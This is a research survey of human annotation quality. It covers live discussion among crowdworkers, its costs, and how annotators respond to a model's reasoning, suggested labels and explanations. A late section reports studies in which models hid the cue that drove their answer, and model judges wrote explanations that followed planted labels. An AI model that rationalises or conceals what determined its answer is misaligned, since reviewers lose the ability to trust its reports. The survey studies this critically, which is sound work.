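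Everyone in the discussion condition wrote justifications before the first chat, so the 16.7-point gain probably doesn't include much of the benefit of explaining one's own answer. The design doesn't show which feature of live chat mattered, because workers could answer each other's points but also spent far longer on each disputed sentence.

The choice of sentences is a weakness in both experiments. Drapeau and colleagues started with the 25 sentences on which earlier workers had done worst and kept the 20 that were positive instances of "lived in". Yes was therefore always the right answer, so a procedure that only made workers more likely to say yes would have increased accuracy. The guidelines' rule about national politicians does lead people to say yes where they might hesitate. Learning that rule is a real improvement, but the test could not detect whether workers then applied it too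 widely. The same concern may extend to the 2018 experiment, since its sentences came from the same data.

Chen and colleagues' second task, based on the board game Codenames, avoids this problem because it has many possible answers. Workers saw about seven to ten candidate words and had to choose the one that was related to a positive clue but to none of the negative clues. With the positive clues "suit" and "tie" and the negative clues "corporation" and "speed", the answer is "card". "Business" fits "suit" but also "corporation", and "knot" fits "tie" but is also a unit of speed.

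Twelve workers discussed seven such puzzles, and their average accuracy rose from 66.7% to 98.8%. If each worker answered all seven, wrong answers fell from 28 to 1 out of 84. The study had no comparison group without discussion, and workers earned an extra $0.25 for ending a discussion with the correct answer. Still, a second look alone seems unlikely to have had such a large effect.

The puzzles are also close to ideal for discussion. The researchers had tested them on experts to make sure that each had a single best answer and convincing arguments against every other candidate. A worker who has missed that a knot is a unit of speed only needs to be told. Longer chats were more likely to end on the correct word, whereas length made no significant difference for the "lived in" sentences. Many annotation tasks have no decisive clue, like the meaning of "knot", for a colleague to point out.

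Based on the transcripts, the researchers attributed 79% of workers' changes of mind on the sentences to a convincing argument, 18% to a better grasp of the rules and 3% to agreement about what a concept meant. On the word puzzles, the figures were 55%, 17% and 28%. Workers could also be convinced of a wrong answer. They cited the rules by their short names in 70% of all discussions, but those discussions were not significantly more likely to converge.

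### Pairs, vague concepts and expert teams

In the experiments so far, people formed an opinion alone before they heard anyone else's. In *From Explainability to Explanation*, Attari, Schlangen and Heckmann (2019) had pairs of crowdworkers work together from the start. One partner proposed an answer in a chat, and the other had to agree to it explicitly. The tasks were to describe what distinguishes two kinds of bird in a set of photographs, to find the rule behind a set of patterned blocks, and to answer a simple question about a short text. For each task, the researchers compared 40 answers from pairs with 40 from individuals, judging by hand whether each was correct.

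| Task | Pairs | Individuals |
|---|---|---|
| Birds | 92.5% | 85% |
| Texts | 90% | 85% |
| Blocks | 57.5% | 50% |

Attari and colleagues took this as support for the idea that collaboration improves answers. Pairs did better on every task, but by only two or three answers out of 40, and the paper reports no significance test. Across the three tasks, pairs got 96 of 120 answers right and individuals got 88. If pairs were no better than individuals, a gap at least that large would still occur about one time in five. The researchers also removed dialogues in which someone left or clearly failed to follow the instructions, but they don't mention filtering individuals' answers in a similar way.

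In 36% of the bird dialogues and more than half of the others, one person proposed an answer and the partner accepted it without discussion. Attari and colleagues suspect that the texts were too easy to need discussion and the blocks so hard that people gave up. In about 65% of cases, the partner who wrote more also proposed the final answer. The partners did not record separate answers first, so they had no known disagreement to discuss, and a partner who had noticed nothing wrong could agree. In Cicero, by contrast, people discuss only after they are known to disagree.

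Disagreement can also show what the guidelines should have covered. *Revolt* (Chang, Amershi and Kamar, 2017) collects the cases on which workers disagree and has workers group related items. The requester then decides which groups belong in the category. If the category is "cars", for example, someone has to decide whether a toy car counts, and workers cannot find the answer by arguing. The collaborative version produced more accurate labels at lower cost than non-collaborative versions, although it cost more than ordinary labelling. Accuracy here means agreement with the boundary the requester chose, so this is evidence that collaboration can clarify a vague concept, and only indirectly that it corrects mistakes.

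Annotation projects with trained staff usually hold meetings to discuss difficult cases. *The GDN-CC Dataset* (2026) reports accuracy before and after such a meeting. Graduate students in political science marked passages in contributions to citizen consultations as statements, premises or solutions. After a third of the work, four of the five annotators met to discuss their difficulties and the contributions that two people had annotated very differently. Median accuracy then rose from 0.63 to 0.77, but mean accuracy rose only from 0.64 to 0.66. Because the median rose so much more than the mean, some scores probably fell. The annotators had also gained practice by then, so the figures don't isolate the meeting's effect.

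Before-and-after figures are even harder to interpret when annotators have seen the reference labels. In *DeliChess* (2026), a dataset of group conversations about chess puzzles, twelve trainee annotators labelled 34 messages, then revised their labels with the reference labels visible. Their agreement with the reference rose from 65.4% to 92.3%, and mean κ rose from 0.494 to 0.884. According to the paper, the later scores measure how people responded to the reference, not independent agreement. A meeting in which a project leader explains the right answers could produce the same pattern, even if none of the annotators were convinced.

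Medicine relies heavily on expert panels. Schaekermann and colleagues noted in 2018 that group deliberation is a typical way to get high-quality answers in medicine, but that little work had shown when it leads to better decisions. This is hard to test with a panel's own labels, because if a team uses the panel's agreed label as the gold label, the panel is 100% accurate by definition. A fair test needs later information that the panel did not have, such as a biopsy result. Even without such a test, records of what specialists disagreed about could show which rules need rewriting in medical imaging's scoring manuals, which are regularly revised to make readers more consistent.

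### What live discussion costs

Discussion has to do better than whatever else the same money would buy. The reported times and payments vary a lot between procedures.

| Procedure | Time per worker | Pay per worker, before most bonuses |
|---|---|---|
| Answer only (Drapeau and colleagues) | 15 minutes for 20 sentences | $0.05 per answer |
| Answer, justify and reconsider in writing (Drapeau and colleagues) | 25 minutes for 20 sentences | $0.05 per step |
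| Reconsider after a written counterargument (Chen and colleagues) | 14 seconds per item | $0.05 per item |
| Live chat about a sentence (Chen and colleagues) | 225 seconds per discussion | $0.50 per discussion |
| Live chat about a word puzzle (Chen and colleagues) | 124 seconds per discussion | $0.50 per discussion |
| Four stages in groups of three (Schaekermann and colleagues) | about an hour for ten texts | $6 |
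| Working in pairs (Attari and colleagues) | 5 to 6 minutes per dialogue | $0.14 per minute, for up to four minutes |

The hour given for the four-stage procedure excludes the breaks between stages. A group of three cost $18, or $1.80 per text if all ten texts were in dispute. Much of the cost of live chat comes from waiting. Chen and colleagues paid workers while they waited for a partner's reply, and expected a version without simultaneous chat to be much cheaper. That version would be more like the written workflow, and might lose some of live chat's advantage over it.

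In Cicero, one discussion about a sentence cost $1 for the two workers together, enough to buy 20 more answers at $0.05 each. On the hardest sentences, those answers would have added almost nothing. Drapeau and colleagues found that the majority answer stopped changing after three or four workers, often when it was wrong, and that further votes added no information. They simulated budgets of up to $1.20 per question by drawing repeatedly on the answers they had collected. A simple majority vote reached 58% accuracy. Expectation maximisation, a statistical method that weights votes by each worker's estimated reliability, reached 64%. The full written workflow, with discerning workers and the same statistical method, reached 84%.

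This comparison at equal cost is the strongest economic argument for having annotators exchange reasons, but the researchers had picked the sentences because earlier workers got them wrong. On ordinary items, where most annotators are right, a third vote will often settle a disagreement for a few cents. A team labelling training data may also gain more by labelling new items than by perfecting old labels, while a test set needs correct labels on its existing items.

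One way to reduce the work is to reserve discussion for items that need it. Drapeau and colleagues considered asking for written arguments only after workers disagreed. That saves effort when most items are easy, but on hard items the first few people to disagree have nothing to read. They instead asked the first worker for a justification straight away, which wastes at most one small task per item. Annotators' predictions are less useful for choosing which items to discuss. In the 2018 experiment, workers were 61% accurate at predicting whether others would disagree on the relation task, where guessing would give 50%, and did no better than chance on sarcasm.

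## What happens when annotators read a model's reasoning but not its answer

Annotators who read a model's reasoning avoid the waiting that slows live discussion. But they may copy the model's answer instead of weighing its reasons, so some researchers show them the reasons without the answer.

### The ReasonScaffold experiment

Muthya Sudheendra and Srivastava tested this idea on utterances from conversations. Their protocol first appeared in March 2026 as ReasonAlign, in *Evaluating Reasoning-Based Scaffolds for Human-AI Co-Annotation*, and was renamed ReasonScaffold in a later version. In one task, annotators marked the sentiment of an utterance as positive, negative or neutral. In the other, they decided whether it expressed an opinion, such as a preference or a personal judgement. Four experienced annotators per task labelled 500 utterances, using the same definitions and examples but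 without practising together beforehand.

The annotators first labelled everything alone. They then reconsidered their labels while looking at the model's made-up examples and step-by-step analysis, but not its label. The examples showed where the model drew the boundaries between categories. The analysis identified cues such as hedges, intensifiers and indirect complaints, and explained how neighbouring categories differ.

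| Task | κ before reasoning | κ after reasoning | Labels revised |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment | 0.76 | 0.98 | 0.74% |
| Opinion | 0.73 | 0.85 | 1.05% |

Muthya Sudheendra and Srivastava conclude that the reasoning helped with a few ambiguous utterances and did not affect the rest. *RADAR* (2025) also reports higher agreement when annotators saw a model's reasoning while drawing boxes around the relevant parts of a chart, but they could see the answer too.

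ReasonScaffold did not measure accuracy, so the annotators may have agreed on better labels or on worse ones. It reports that a "substantial portion" of the initial disagreements disappeared but gives no figure. It also had no group that revised its labels without seeing any reasoning. In Schaekermann and colleagues' experiment, a second look alone made no detectable difference to accuracy. But so few labels changed in ReasonScaffold (0.74% of 2,000, or about 15) that a second look might explain much of the result, since annotators could have caught some of those slips just by rereading.

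### Whether the figures fit together

It is surprising that so few revisions could raise κ so much. Let D be the share of utterances on which an average pair of annotators disagrees, and Pₑ the chance agreement. The definition of κ then gives

D = (1 − κ) × (1 − Pₑ)

When an annotator changes one label, this removes at most one disagreement with each colleague. If annotators revise a share r of their labels on average, D can therefore fall by at most 2r, with each member of a pair contributing r. If chance agreement is the same before and after,

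2r ≥ (κ after − κ before) × (1 − Pₑ)

For sentiment, 2r is 0.0148 and κ rose by 0.22, so chance agreement (Pₑ) must be at least 0.93, which requires roughly 97% of the labels to belong to one class. For opinion, about 90% must belong to one class. The next table gives the smallest share of labels that annotators could have revised to produce the reported κ values. For sentiment, it assumes the two smaller classes are equally common.

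| Share of labels in the largest class | Sentiment: minimum revised | Opinion: minimum revised |
|---|---|---|
| All classes equal | 7.3% | 3.0% |
| 80% | 3.7% | 1.9% |
| 90% | 2.0% | 1.1% |
| 97% | 0.6% | 0.3% |
| *Reported revisions* | *0.74%* | *1.05%* |

With three equally common sentiment classes, annotators would have had to revise about ten times as many labels as the paper reports.

The paper's text gives no class distribution, so the figures are questionable but not proven wrong. Much everyday conversation is neutral, so the utterances may have been that one-sided. If they were, the improvement is much smaller than it looks from the κ values. An average pair would have disagreed about at most 8 of the 500 utterances before reading the model's reasoning, and fewer than one afterwards.

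If the classes were only just uneven enough, almost every revision must also have come from an annotator who had disagreed with all three colleagues and then switched to their shared label, since any other change removes fewer disagreements. The annotators couldn't see one another's labels, so either these annotators had made mistakes that were obvious on rereading, or the model's text led them to the majority's answer.

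The paper's Brier score for sentiment is also hard to reconcile with such uneven classes. Muthya Sudheendra and Srivastava used this score, the average squared error of a set of forecasts, to compare the model's hidden probabilities with the human consensus. Lower is better, and they take the model's 0.09 as a sign of good calibration. But if 97% of labels were in one class, giving the same forecast for every utterance, based only on how common each class is, would score 0.07 or less. Either the model's probabilities were worse than this constant forecast, or the classes were more balanced and the revision rate doesn't fit the κ values.

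The paper's figures may come from different sets of labels. It sometimes refers to "the two annotators", although four people worked on each task. Even if κ covers only one pair and those two made all the revisions, about 93% of the sentiment labels would have to be in one class. The revision rate is also slightly odd, because 0.74% of 2,000 labels is 14.8, which is not a whole number. The counts for each class before and after revision would settle the matter.

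### Reasoning can give the label away

Annotators may be able to infer a model's answer from its reasoning even when the label is hidden. Suppose a customer says, "I've been on hold for forty minutes." One annotator marks this as neutral because it only states a fact. The annotator then reads in the model's analysis that people usually mention a long wait to complain, and that this separates the remark from a neutral report. The word "negative" doesn't appear in the analysis, but the annotator could easily guess that it was the model's answer.

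Muthya Sudheendra and Srivastava acknowledge that they did not measure anchoring directly, and their three reasons for doubting that the annotators were anchored on the model's view do not rule it out. The first is that the annotators revised few labels, but annotators who followed the model completely would also revise few if they already agreed with it on most utterances. The second is that the revisions went in both directions, which would also happen if the model's view was more positive than theirs on some utterances and more negative on others. The third is that κ compares annotators with each other, not with the model, but people who all follow the same text will agree with each other.

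The researchers also ran the model three times on 100 utterances, and its probabilities were very similar each time (a correlation of 0.94). The model is therefore consistent, but it could be making the same errors in every run.

It would be fairly easy to test how much the reasoning reveals about the model's answer. One could show people the reasoning without the utterance and ask them to guess the model's label, or have a classifier do the same. Kizilcec, in *LLM Reasoning Predicts When Models Are Right*, used the words in models' reasoning on 30,300 classroom utterances to predict whether the models' labels were correct, and the same method could predict the labels themselves. The researchers could also check whether annotators' second labels were closer to the model's hidden answer than their first.

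Even then, movement towards the model's answer might be good. When the model is right, annotators who learn from its reasons and annotators who merely defer to it choose the same label. Researchers can tell the two groups apart only on items where the hidden answer is wrong, and they need gold labels to find those items.

### Evidence without a verdict

*Human-AI Complementarity* (Jain, Bridgers and colleagues, 2025) used a fact-checking task with gold labels. Crowdworkers, who could search the web, judged whether sentences written by Google's Gemini model were accurate. An AI assistant had already researched each sentence. Its full output contained search results, quotations from web pages, reasoning about each claim, a verdict and a confidence level. Nine groups saw different parts of this output or a pair of opposing arguments, and a tenth worked without help.

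The main analysis covers the 280 sentences on which the assistant was least confident. The assistant's verdict was right for 60.5% of them, while unassisted workers were right 69.3% of the time. Accuracy was highest, at 73.3% (p = 0.023), when workers saw the search results and quotations without the assistant's reasoning or verdict. No other version significantly improved accuracy. One p-value of 0.023 among nine comparisons is modest evidence on its own.

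Jain and colleagues then split the sentences by whether the assistant's verdict was right, even for workers who had not seen it.

| What workers saw | Accuracy when the verdict was right | Accuracy when the verdict was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| No assistance | 71.3% | 61.5% |
| Search results and quotations | 79.3% | 64.0% |

The quotations did not make workers less accurate when the model's verdict was wrong, which suggests that workers were checking the sentence against the quotations rather than using them to guess the verdict and follow it. The exact size of the gain is less clear, because the two unassisted figures give an overall accuracy of about 67%, not 69.3%, if workers rated the sentences equally often.

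Adding reasoning without a verdict was less successful. Workers' accuracy improved when the hidden verdict was right, but it fell below that of the unassisted group when the verdict was wrong, though not significantly (p > 0.054). This pattern would appear if the reasoning partly revealed the verdict, which would be unsurprising because it explained whether each claim in the sentence was accurate. *ReasonScaffold* leaves out the label but keeps this kind of explanation. Reasoning may also add little once people know the answer. In *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026), participants who had already seen a model's prediction became more confident after reading its explanation, but no more accurate.

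In a later round, search results and quotations no longer made a significant difference on the hard sentences (p = 0.647). Workers from the same pool had more practice by then, and their unassisted accuracy on the full set of 1,918 sentences had risen from 75.1% to 82.7%. An aid that helps new annotators may therefore waste experienced annotators' time.

Quotations work well for fact-checking because the evidence is outside the sentence being checked and someone has to find it. A sentiment annotator already has the whole utterance. The closest equivalent would be to highlight the words "on hold for forty minutes" without explaining them, but the annotator who called the remark neutral has presumably already read them.

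### Arguments for every label

A model can also argue for each possible label, so that its text doesn't favour any of them. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) did this in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, using pairs of statements about little-known developments in science and technology. In one pair, the first statement was that American policy in the 1970s restricted an existing market for supersonic aircraft, and the second was that it supported exploratory research. Participants chose the statement they believed, read a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5, and chose again. Each copy defended one statement in three turns of up to 100 words.

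Accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6% (p = 0.028). In a separate condition, participants questioned a single model that argued for one statement, which was sometimes the false one. Their accuracy did not change significantly (from 51.3% to 48.8%). *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025) likewise found that people judged claims about COVID-19 more accurately after a debate than after hearing from one AI adviser.

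Part of the 16-point gain could have come from the debate making participants unsure. They chose between two statements, and their initial accuracy was below the 50% expected from guessing. If the debate had only confused them into guessing, their accuracy would still have risen by almost 9 points. Participants with a single adviser started slightly above 50%, so guessing would not have raised their accuracy. The study had no group that chose again without reading anything.

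Other participants in the same study read a debate before discussing it in small groups. Their accuracy rose from 52.0% to 63.0% after reading. Guessing can't explain this gain, but it was not significant after correction for multiple tests (p = 0.118). Together, the two results make it likely that the arguments helped, but they don't show by how much.

Jain and colleagues found no such benefit. One of their groups saw two full outputs from the assistant, one arguing that the sentence was accurate and the other that it was inaccurate. These workers did about as well as the unassisted group, whether the assistant's own verdict was right or wrong. Jain and colleagues suggest that the workers may have ignored the arguments. Drapeau and colleagues also found that showing workers a human-written argument for each side before they answered did not make correct answers more likely.

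The choice of items may explain some of the difference. Jain and colleagues used sentences on which repeated runs of the assistant had reached conflicting verdicts, so it may have been able to argue almost equally well for either side. Their workers could also look things up. Carro and colleagues chose topics that participants were unlikely to know much about, and their debaters could respond to each other over several turns. Arguments for both sides may help most when the annotator knows little and the model knows which statement is true. This limits how useful such arguments are for annotation, because a team that could rely on the model to know the answer would have less need for annotators.

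Carro and colleagues also tested whether discussing the arguments after reading them improved accuracy, which was 63.0% before the discussion and 62.2% after. Taking a majority vote of individual answers worked better. When the researchers formed groups from people who had read the debates, the groups' majority answers went from 43.1% correct before reading to 62.5% after (p = 0.028). Giving more weight to confident participants raised the final figure to 65.3%. These groups reused answers from the other conditions, so they are not an independent replication, but they suggest that a team whose annotators have read both sides can take a majority vote instead of holding a discussion.

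## Do annotators notice when the model is wrong?

Many teams show annotators a model's label and ask them to approve or correct it, a practice called pre-annotation. ReasonScaffold hid the label to avoid anchoring, but in pre-annotation people can copy it, so the quality of the final data depends on how many wrong labels they approve and how many right ones they change.

### Suggested labels without reasons

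*Just Put a Human in the Loop?* (Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara, 2025) measured how much suggestions alone change the labels people choose. The main data were 200 quotes from group conversations in New York about COVID-19 and vaccination. Annotators could apply any of 20 labels, such as mistrust of vaccines or the influence of family and friends. Five crowdworkers labelled each quote. A control group saw only the quote, and three other groups also saw labels suggested by GPT-4, without reasons. The suggestions appeared as "suggested tags", as "suggested tags from AI", or as highlighted options in the answer form.

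The table gives the share of GPT-4's suggested labels that annotators also applied. The ranges cover the three ways of presenting the suggestions.

| Annotators who had to apply the label | Without suggestions | With suggestions |
|---|---|---|
| At least 3 of 5 | 40% | 81–87% |
| At least 4 of 5 | 24% | 56–65% |
| All 5 | 8% | 28–38% |

A majority vote gave no protection, because all five annotators saw the same suggestion. Suppose each person working alone has a 45% chance of applying a label that GPT-4 would suggest. At least three out of five will apply it 41% of the time. If seeing the suggestion raises each person's chance to 70%, the majority will apply it 84% of the time. A 25-point shift in individual judgements therefore becomes a 43-point shift in the final labels. These invented probabilities match the first row of the table well but predict fewer unanimous votes than there were,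 probably because some suggestions were much more plausible than others.

The suggestions also made GPT-4 appear better than it otherwise would. Its average F1 was 0.47 against the majority labels of unassisted annotators and 0.79 against the labels of people who had seen its suggestions as text, although GPT-4's own labels were the same in both comparisons. Llama 3.1 70B rose from 0.44 to 0.79 in the same way. A team that has people review a model's labels and then tests the model against those reviewed labels will therefore overrate it.

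The suggestions could also change what a social scientist concludes from the data. Unassisted annotators found 4 quotes in which someone based a vaccine decision on data. With GPT-4's suggestions listed as text, annotators found 19, which made reliance on data one of the more common motives.

The study can't show that GPT-4 misled people, because it had no expert gold labels. Unassisted crowdworkers agreed with each other only to a low or medium degree, and with 20 labels to consider, they may have overlooked some that the suggestions would have brought to their attention. The true number could be closer to 19 than to 4. Schroeder and colleagues argue that the team would need to be confident that the model understands each concept better than people do. The two models agreed with each other (F1 of 0.62) more than either agreed with unassisted people, so they seem to share an interpretation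 of the labels that differs from people's and may or may not be better.

Annotators who saw suggestions weren't faster, though they also had to answer an extra question about how helpful the suggestions were. They felt more confident and mostly reported a better understanding of the task. They failed simple check questions about as often as the control group. Those questions used labels that nearly everyone had agreed on in an earlier exercise, so the questions could detect annotators who weren't reading but not those who accepted doubtful suggestions.

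Experts may be harder to sway than crowdworkers. In *Analysis of Automatic Annotation Suggestions for Hard Discourse-Level Tasks in Expert Domains* (Schulz, Meyer and colleagues, 2019), specialists in medicine and teaching marked the steps of reasoning in students' written diagnoses. Some received suggestions from a small neural network trained on earlier annotations, and were told to accept a suggestion only if they would have marked the same passage anyway. The researchers report gains in speed and performance without noteworthy bias. When the specialists unknowingly relabelled 50 texts, those with suggestions were about as consistent with their earlier labels as those without.

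The agreement figures for the teaching texts are less reassuring. Schulz and colleagues used a version of Krippendorff's alpha that also accounts for where each marked passage starts and ends. Over the whole experiment, agreement was 0.75 between the two annotators with suggestions, 0.69 between the two without, and 0.68 across the pairs. If the suggestions had made the first pair more accurate, that pair should also have agreed more with their unassisted colleagues, putting agreement across the pairs between 0.69 and 0.75. With only two annotators in each group, this is only weak evidence, but it fits a mild shared bias towards the suggestions better than an improvement in accuracy.

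### Which errors people catch

Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025), in *Bias in the Loop*, ran a much larger experiment with gold labels. They showed 2,784 crowdworkers ten tables of greenhouse gas emissions from company reports. Above each table was a claim such as "The 2020 Scope 3 emissions are 533, according to the AI", and the worker had to say whether it was correct. (Scopes separate a company's direct emissions, those from the electricity it buys, and those from the rest of its supply chain.) The researchers wrote the claims themselves to control which ones were wrong. They scored only the last seven tables, where four claims were wrong and three were right.

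Average accuracy was 66% to 68%. A participant would have scored 57% by rejecting every suggestion and 43% by accepting every one. All participants saw suggestions, so their accuracy without them is unknown.

People noticed errors more often when they could find them by reading the table carefully than when they had to apply a definition from the instructions. They caught 82% of wrong digits and about 77% of values taken from the wrong year or scope, but only 31% of errors that broke a definition, even though the definitions were at the bottom of every screen. This is worrying for annotation because a model that misapplies a guideline is likely to make the same mistake on every similar item.

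Beck and colleagues also varied how much effort it took to reject a suggestion. Half the workers had to type the correct value whenever they rejected one, while the others only had to mark it as wrong. Workers who had to type the value rejected fewer suggestions and let more errors through, yet their accuracy was slightly higher, at 68% against 66% (p = 0.028).

These results are compatible because fewer rejections also means fewer mistaken rejections. Let u be the share of wrong suggestions that people accept (undercorrection) and o the share of right suggestions that they reject (overcorrection). Accuracy on the seven tables is then

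accuracy = [4 × (1 − u) + 3 × (1 − o)] / 7

For example, if the typing requirement raises u by 3 points and lowers o by 9, accuracy rises by about 2 points even though more of the model's errors reach the dataset.

One unusual table may have contributed to the higher accuracy. Its suggestion was right, but recognising this required knowing two ways of counting emissions from purchased electricity, and only 21% of people judged it correctly. The study design implies that this table was among the seven that were scored. If so, a worker who thought the value was wrong but didn't want to type a new one would have scored a point by accepting it. The difference in accuracy disappeared in a regression that controlled for workers' characteristics and the time they spent. The fall in rejections remained, so it is the more dependable finding.

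Beck and colleagues call annotators' attitudes to AI the strongest predictor of performance. A week before the task, 1,230 of the participants answered a survey about AI and automation. Those with a more favourable view accepted more wrong suggestions and were less accurate, even after adjustment for age, sex, ethnicity and time spent. Sceptics caught more errors but also rejected more correct suggestions. Beck and colleagues suggest measuring these attitudes when choosing annotators.

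That advice may not suit a better model. Suspicion helped because most of the scored suggestions were wrong. If a model is right on 90 of 100 items, and a sceptical annotator rejects an extra 10% of its labels whether they are right or wrong, the annotator catches one more error but also rejects nine correct labels. A team needs people who can tell right suggestions from wrong ones, rather than people who generally dislike AI.

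Neither of the other two variations made a clear difference. Workers who saw three wrong suggestions at the start handled the later tables about as well as those who saw three right ones, and a bonus for the most accurate 10% didn't help. Workers spent almost the same time on wrong suggestions as on right ones (54 and 55 seconds), which suggests that the wrong ones did not usually make them hesitate.

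### When the label comes with reasons

In principle, a written explanation could help annotators spot an error, because a wrong label should come with a bad reason. Wang and colleagues tested this in a study presented at CHI 2024, a human-computer interaction conference, and summarised by Megagon Labs. One model labelled texts and explained each label. A second model estimated which labels were likely to be wrong, and people relabelled the most doubtful ones. Some people saw only the text, some also saw the model's label, and some saw the text, the label and the explanation.

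In one task, people judged how two sentences relate, for example whether the first implies or contradicts the second. They were most accurate when they saw both the label and the explanation. In the other task, they identified a writer's stance on an issue, and the three groups did not differ significantly in accuracy. The effect of assistance also depended on whether the model was right. When it was right, more assistance made people more accurate. When it was wrong, seeing its label made them less accurate, and adding the explanation made no difference, so people evidently didn't use the explanations to find the model's mistakes.

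Jain and colleagues found a similar pattern in their fact-checking experiment. Workers who saw the assistant's reasoning and verdict along with its quotations were 86% accurate when the verdict was right, compared with 71.3% for unassisted workers. When the verdict was wrong, they did significantly worse than unassisted workers (p < 0.001), although the interface had warned them that the assistant's summaries could be misleading.

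The overall average concealed both effects. If the model is right on a share a of the items, and seeing its output adds g points of accuracy on those items and costs l points on the rest, the net change is

a × g − (1 − a) × l

The assistant was right on 60.5% of these sentences, and the gain on those, g, was 14.7 points. A loss of about 22 points on the other sentences would cancel it. Overall accuracy did not change significantly, so the actual loss may have been about that large. The assistant replaced some of the workers' errors with its own, which the overall average does not show.

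The formula also shows why the choice of items matters. Both research groups sent people the items on which the model was most likely to be wrong. This is a sensible use of annotators' time, but it lowers *a* and so gives more weight to the harm. Showing the model's answer is therefore riskiest on the items that most need a human check.

Jain and colleagues show that people can still improve accuracy on such items. The assistant alone was right on 87.7% of all 1,918 sentences. Replacing its 280 least certain verdicts with human majority votes raised accuracy to 89.3%, or to 91.3% when the voters had seen quotations. That difference probably overstates the value of the quotations, because the unassisted votes came from an earlier round, when workers had less practice. Unassisted votes from a later round raised accuracy to 90.3%. By then, showing practised workers the assistant's full output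 made them significantly less accurate than giving them no assistance (p = 0.004).

### Evidence or explanation

If explanations persuade people to accept wrong answers, showing them the source may be safer. Irons, Cooper and colleagues (2026) compared the two in *To Believe or Not To Believe*. Participants checked facts that a model had supposedly extracted from three articles about threatened animals, and about 30% of the facts were wrong. One group saw the full article, another saw the three paragraphs that a keyword search ranked as most relevant to the claimed fact, and the third saw a model's explanation of why the fact was correct.

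One article described an attempt to protect the capercaillie, a large Scottish grouse, by leaving food for the animals that raid its nests. The correct finding was that nest predation fell from 53% to 22%, and the wrong version was that breeding success rose by 35%. Readers given only an explanation have to trust its account of the article, because they can't compare the numbers with the relevant paragraph.

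The paragraphs and the explanations both saved time. People with the paragraphs judged the facts about as accurately as people with the full article. People with explanations accepted more of the answers and detected fewer errors, yet their confidence stayed high. There was preliminary evidence that their over-reliance was worse for complex answers, such as a list of recommended actions. Irons and colleagues think the full article may be the best support for these answers.

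This fits Jain and colleagues' finding that quotations alone helped workers without misleading them, and extends it to a task where the evidence is a few paragraphs of a known text. The selection of paragraphs was not neutral, because the search used the claimed fact as its query even when that fact was wrong. But the paragraphs were copied verbatim from the article, so they could not misstate what it said.

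In a fact-checking study, *Show me the evidence* (2026), participants who trusted the AI more used the underlying evidence less (r = −0.29, p < 0.001). One participant explained, "I didn't trust it so had to check what it claimed." The relationship is modest, with trust accounting for about 8% of the variation in evidence use. Causation could also run the other way, if people who skipped the evidence never found a reason to lose trust.

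### Reasons written to fit a label

Irons and colleagues generated the explanations in their experiment by giving a model an answer and telling it to justify that answer. When the answer was wrong, the model sometimes objected and sometimes argued for it anyway. The researchers kept the objections. An annotator who reads such an explanation learns that the model can defend the answer, which is useful only if the model defends wrong answers less convincingly than right ones.

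Bayes' rule, which describes how evidence should change a belief, makes this precise. The odds that a label is right, once a convincing reason has appeared, are

odds before × P(convincing reason | label right) / P(convincing reason | label wrong)

Suppose a model labels 80% of items correctly, so the odds that a given label is right are 4 to 1 before an annotator reads the model's reasoning. If the model can give a convincing reason for 90% of its right labels but only 30% of its wrong ones, a convincing reason raises the odds to 12 to 1, or a 92% chance that the label is right. If it can do so for 90% of its wrong labels too, the odds stay at 4 to 1, and annotators who grow more confident have been persuaded without learning anything about whether the label is right. More fluent writing will make this worse if it improves the model's defence of wrong labels more than its defence of right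 ones.

Models often write out their reasoning before they answer, but the text may still leave out what determined the answer. *Faithful or Fabricated?* (Tapwal, Kumar and Maple, 2026) builds on earlier experiments in which models relied on a hidden cue to choose an answer and didn't mention it in their reasoning.

Their own study concerns model judges, which are models that grade other models' output. Each judge compared two summaries of a document and explained its choice. In most of the tests, the same model had written both summaries as paraphrases, so neither was really better. The researchers labelled one as coming from a language model and the other as coming from older software, then swapped the labels between runs. Since the summaries stayed the same, a judge that relied only on their content should have given the same verdict and reasons.

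To detect reasons that follow the labels, Tapwal and colleagues looked at pairs for which the judge gave the same verdict with misleading labels as with none. They converted each pair of explanations into embeddings, which are lists of numbers that represent a text's meaning, and measured how far apart these were:

drift = (1 − cosine similarity) / 2

Drift is 0 when the two embeddings point in the same direction and 1 when they point in opposite directions. The paper reports drift of about 0.75 to 0.81 for all five judges and concludes that the judges substantially rewrote their explanations even when the verdict stayed the same.

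Those values are hard to accept. A drift of 0.75 means a cosine similarity of −0.5, but two explanations of the same verdict about the same summaries should normally have a clearly positive similarity. When the researchers padded one of the summaries with redundant text, the same kind of judge had a drift of only 0.14 to 0.18. The larger values may be another measure the paper defines, the share of explanations that changed by more than some threshold. Rewording alone also doesn't prove rationalisation, since almost any change to a prompt can alter a model's phrasing.

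A second, more relevant measure scores an explanation 1 if its embedding is nearer to a description of the label that the cue favours, 0 if it is nearer to the opposite label and 0.5 if neither is closer. The average was about 0.43 for Mistral, 0.25 to 0.35 for Llama and at most about 0.10 for the other three models. The paper presents the higher scores as a sign that explanations follow labels. But an explanation that ignored the labels would also be nearer to one description or the other, so the scores need comparing with those of explanations written without labels. Misleading labels also barely changed the verdicts when the models judged in the ordinary way. The judges were small models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, the results have no confidence intervals, and no people read the explanations. The study defines the problem clearly and provides a way to test for it, but gives only weak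 evidence of how common it is.

As a remedy, it proposes making the judge write notes with quotations first, then locking the notes and deriving the scores and verdict from them. After seeing misleading labels and then the true ones, ordinary judges changed their verdict 76% to 85% of the time, compared with 5% to 22% for judges with locked notes. The difference is partly because judges with locked notes usually declared a tie, which was the right answer for two paraphrases. Human annotators could similarly mark the evidence for their own label before they see the model's.

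### Groups that discuss a model's advice

A colleague might catch a model's error that one annotator has missed. In *Are Two Heads Better Than One in AI-Assisted Decision Making?*, Chiang, Lu and colleagues (2023) compared 93 people working alone with 92 groups, each meant to have three members. Everyone read profiles of criminal defendants from Florida and predicted whether each would reoffend within two years. They also saw, without explanation, the prediction of COMPAS, a commercial risk-assessment program that some American courts have used. Groups discussed each case by text chat and had to agree on an answer. The researchers knew whether each defendant had reoffended, so they could score the predictions.

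Groups followed the program more often than individuals did, whether it was right or wrong. When they did overturn a wrong prediction, they were more confident in their decision. In the chat logs, the program gained influence when some members took its prediction as the starting point for their own opinion and when some groups used it to break ties. Groups whose members weighed the defendants' characteristics differently relied on it less, but they weren't more accurate.

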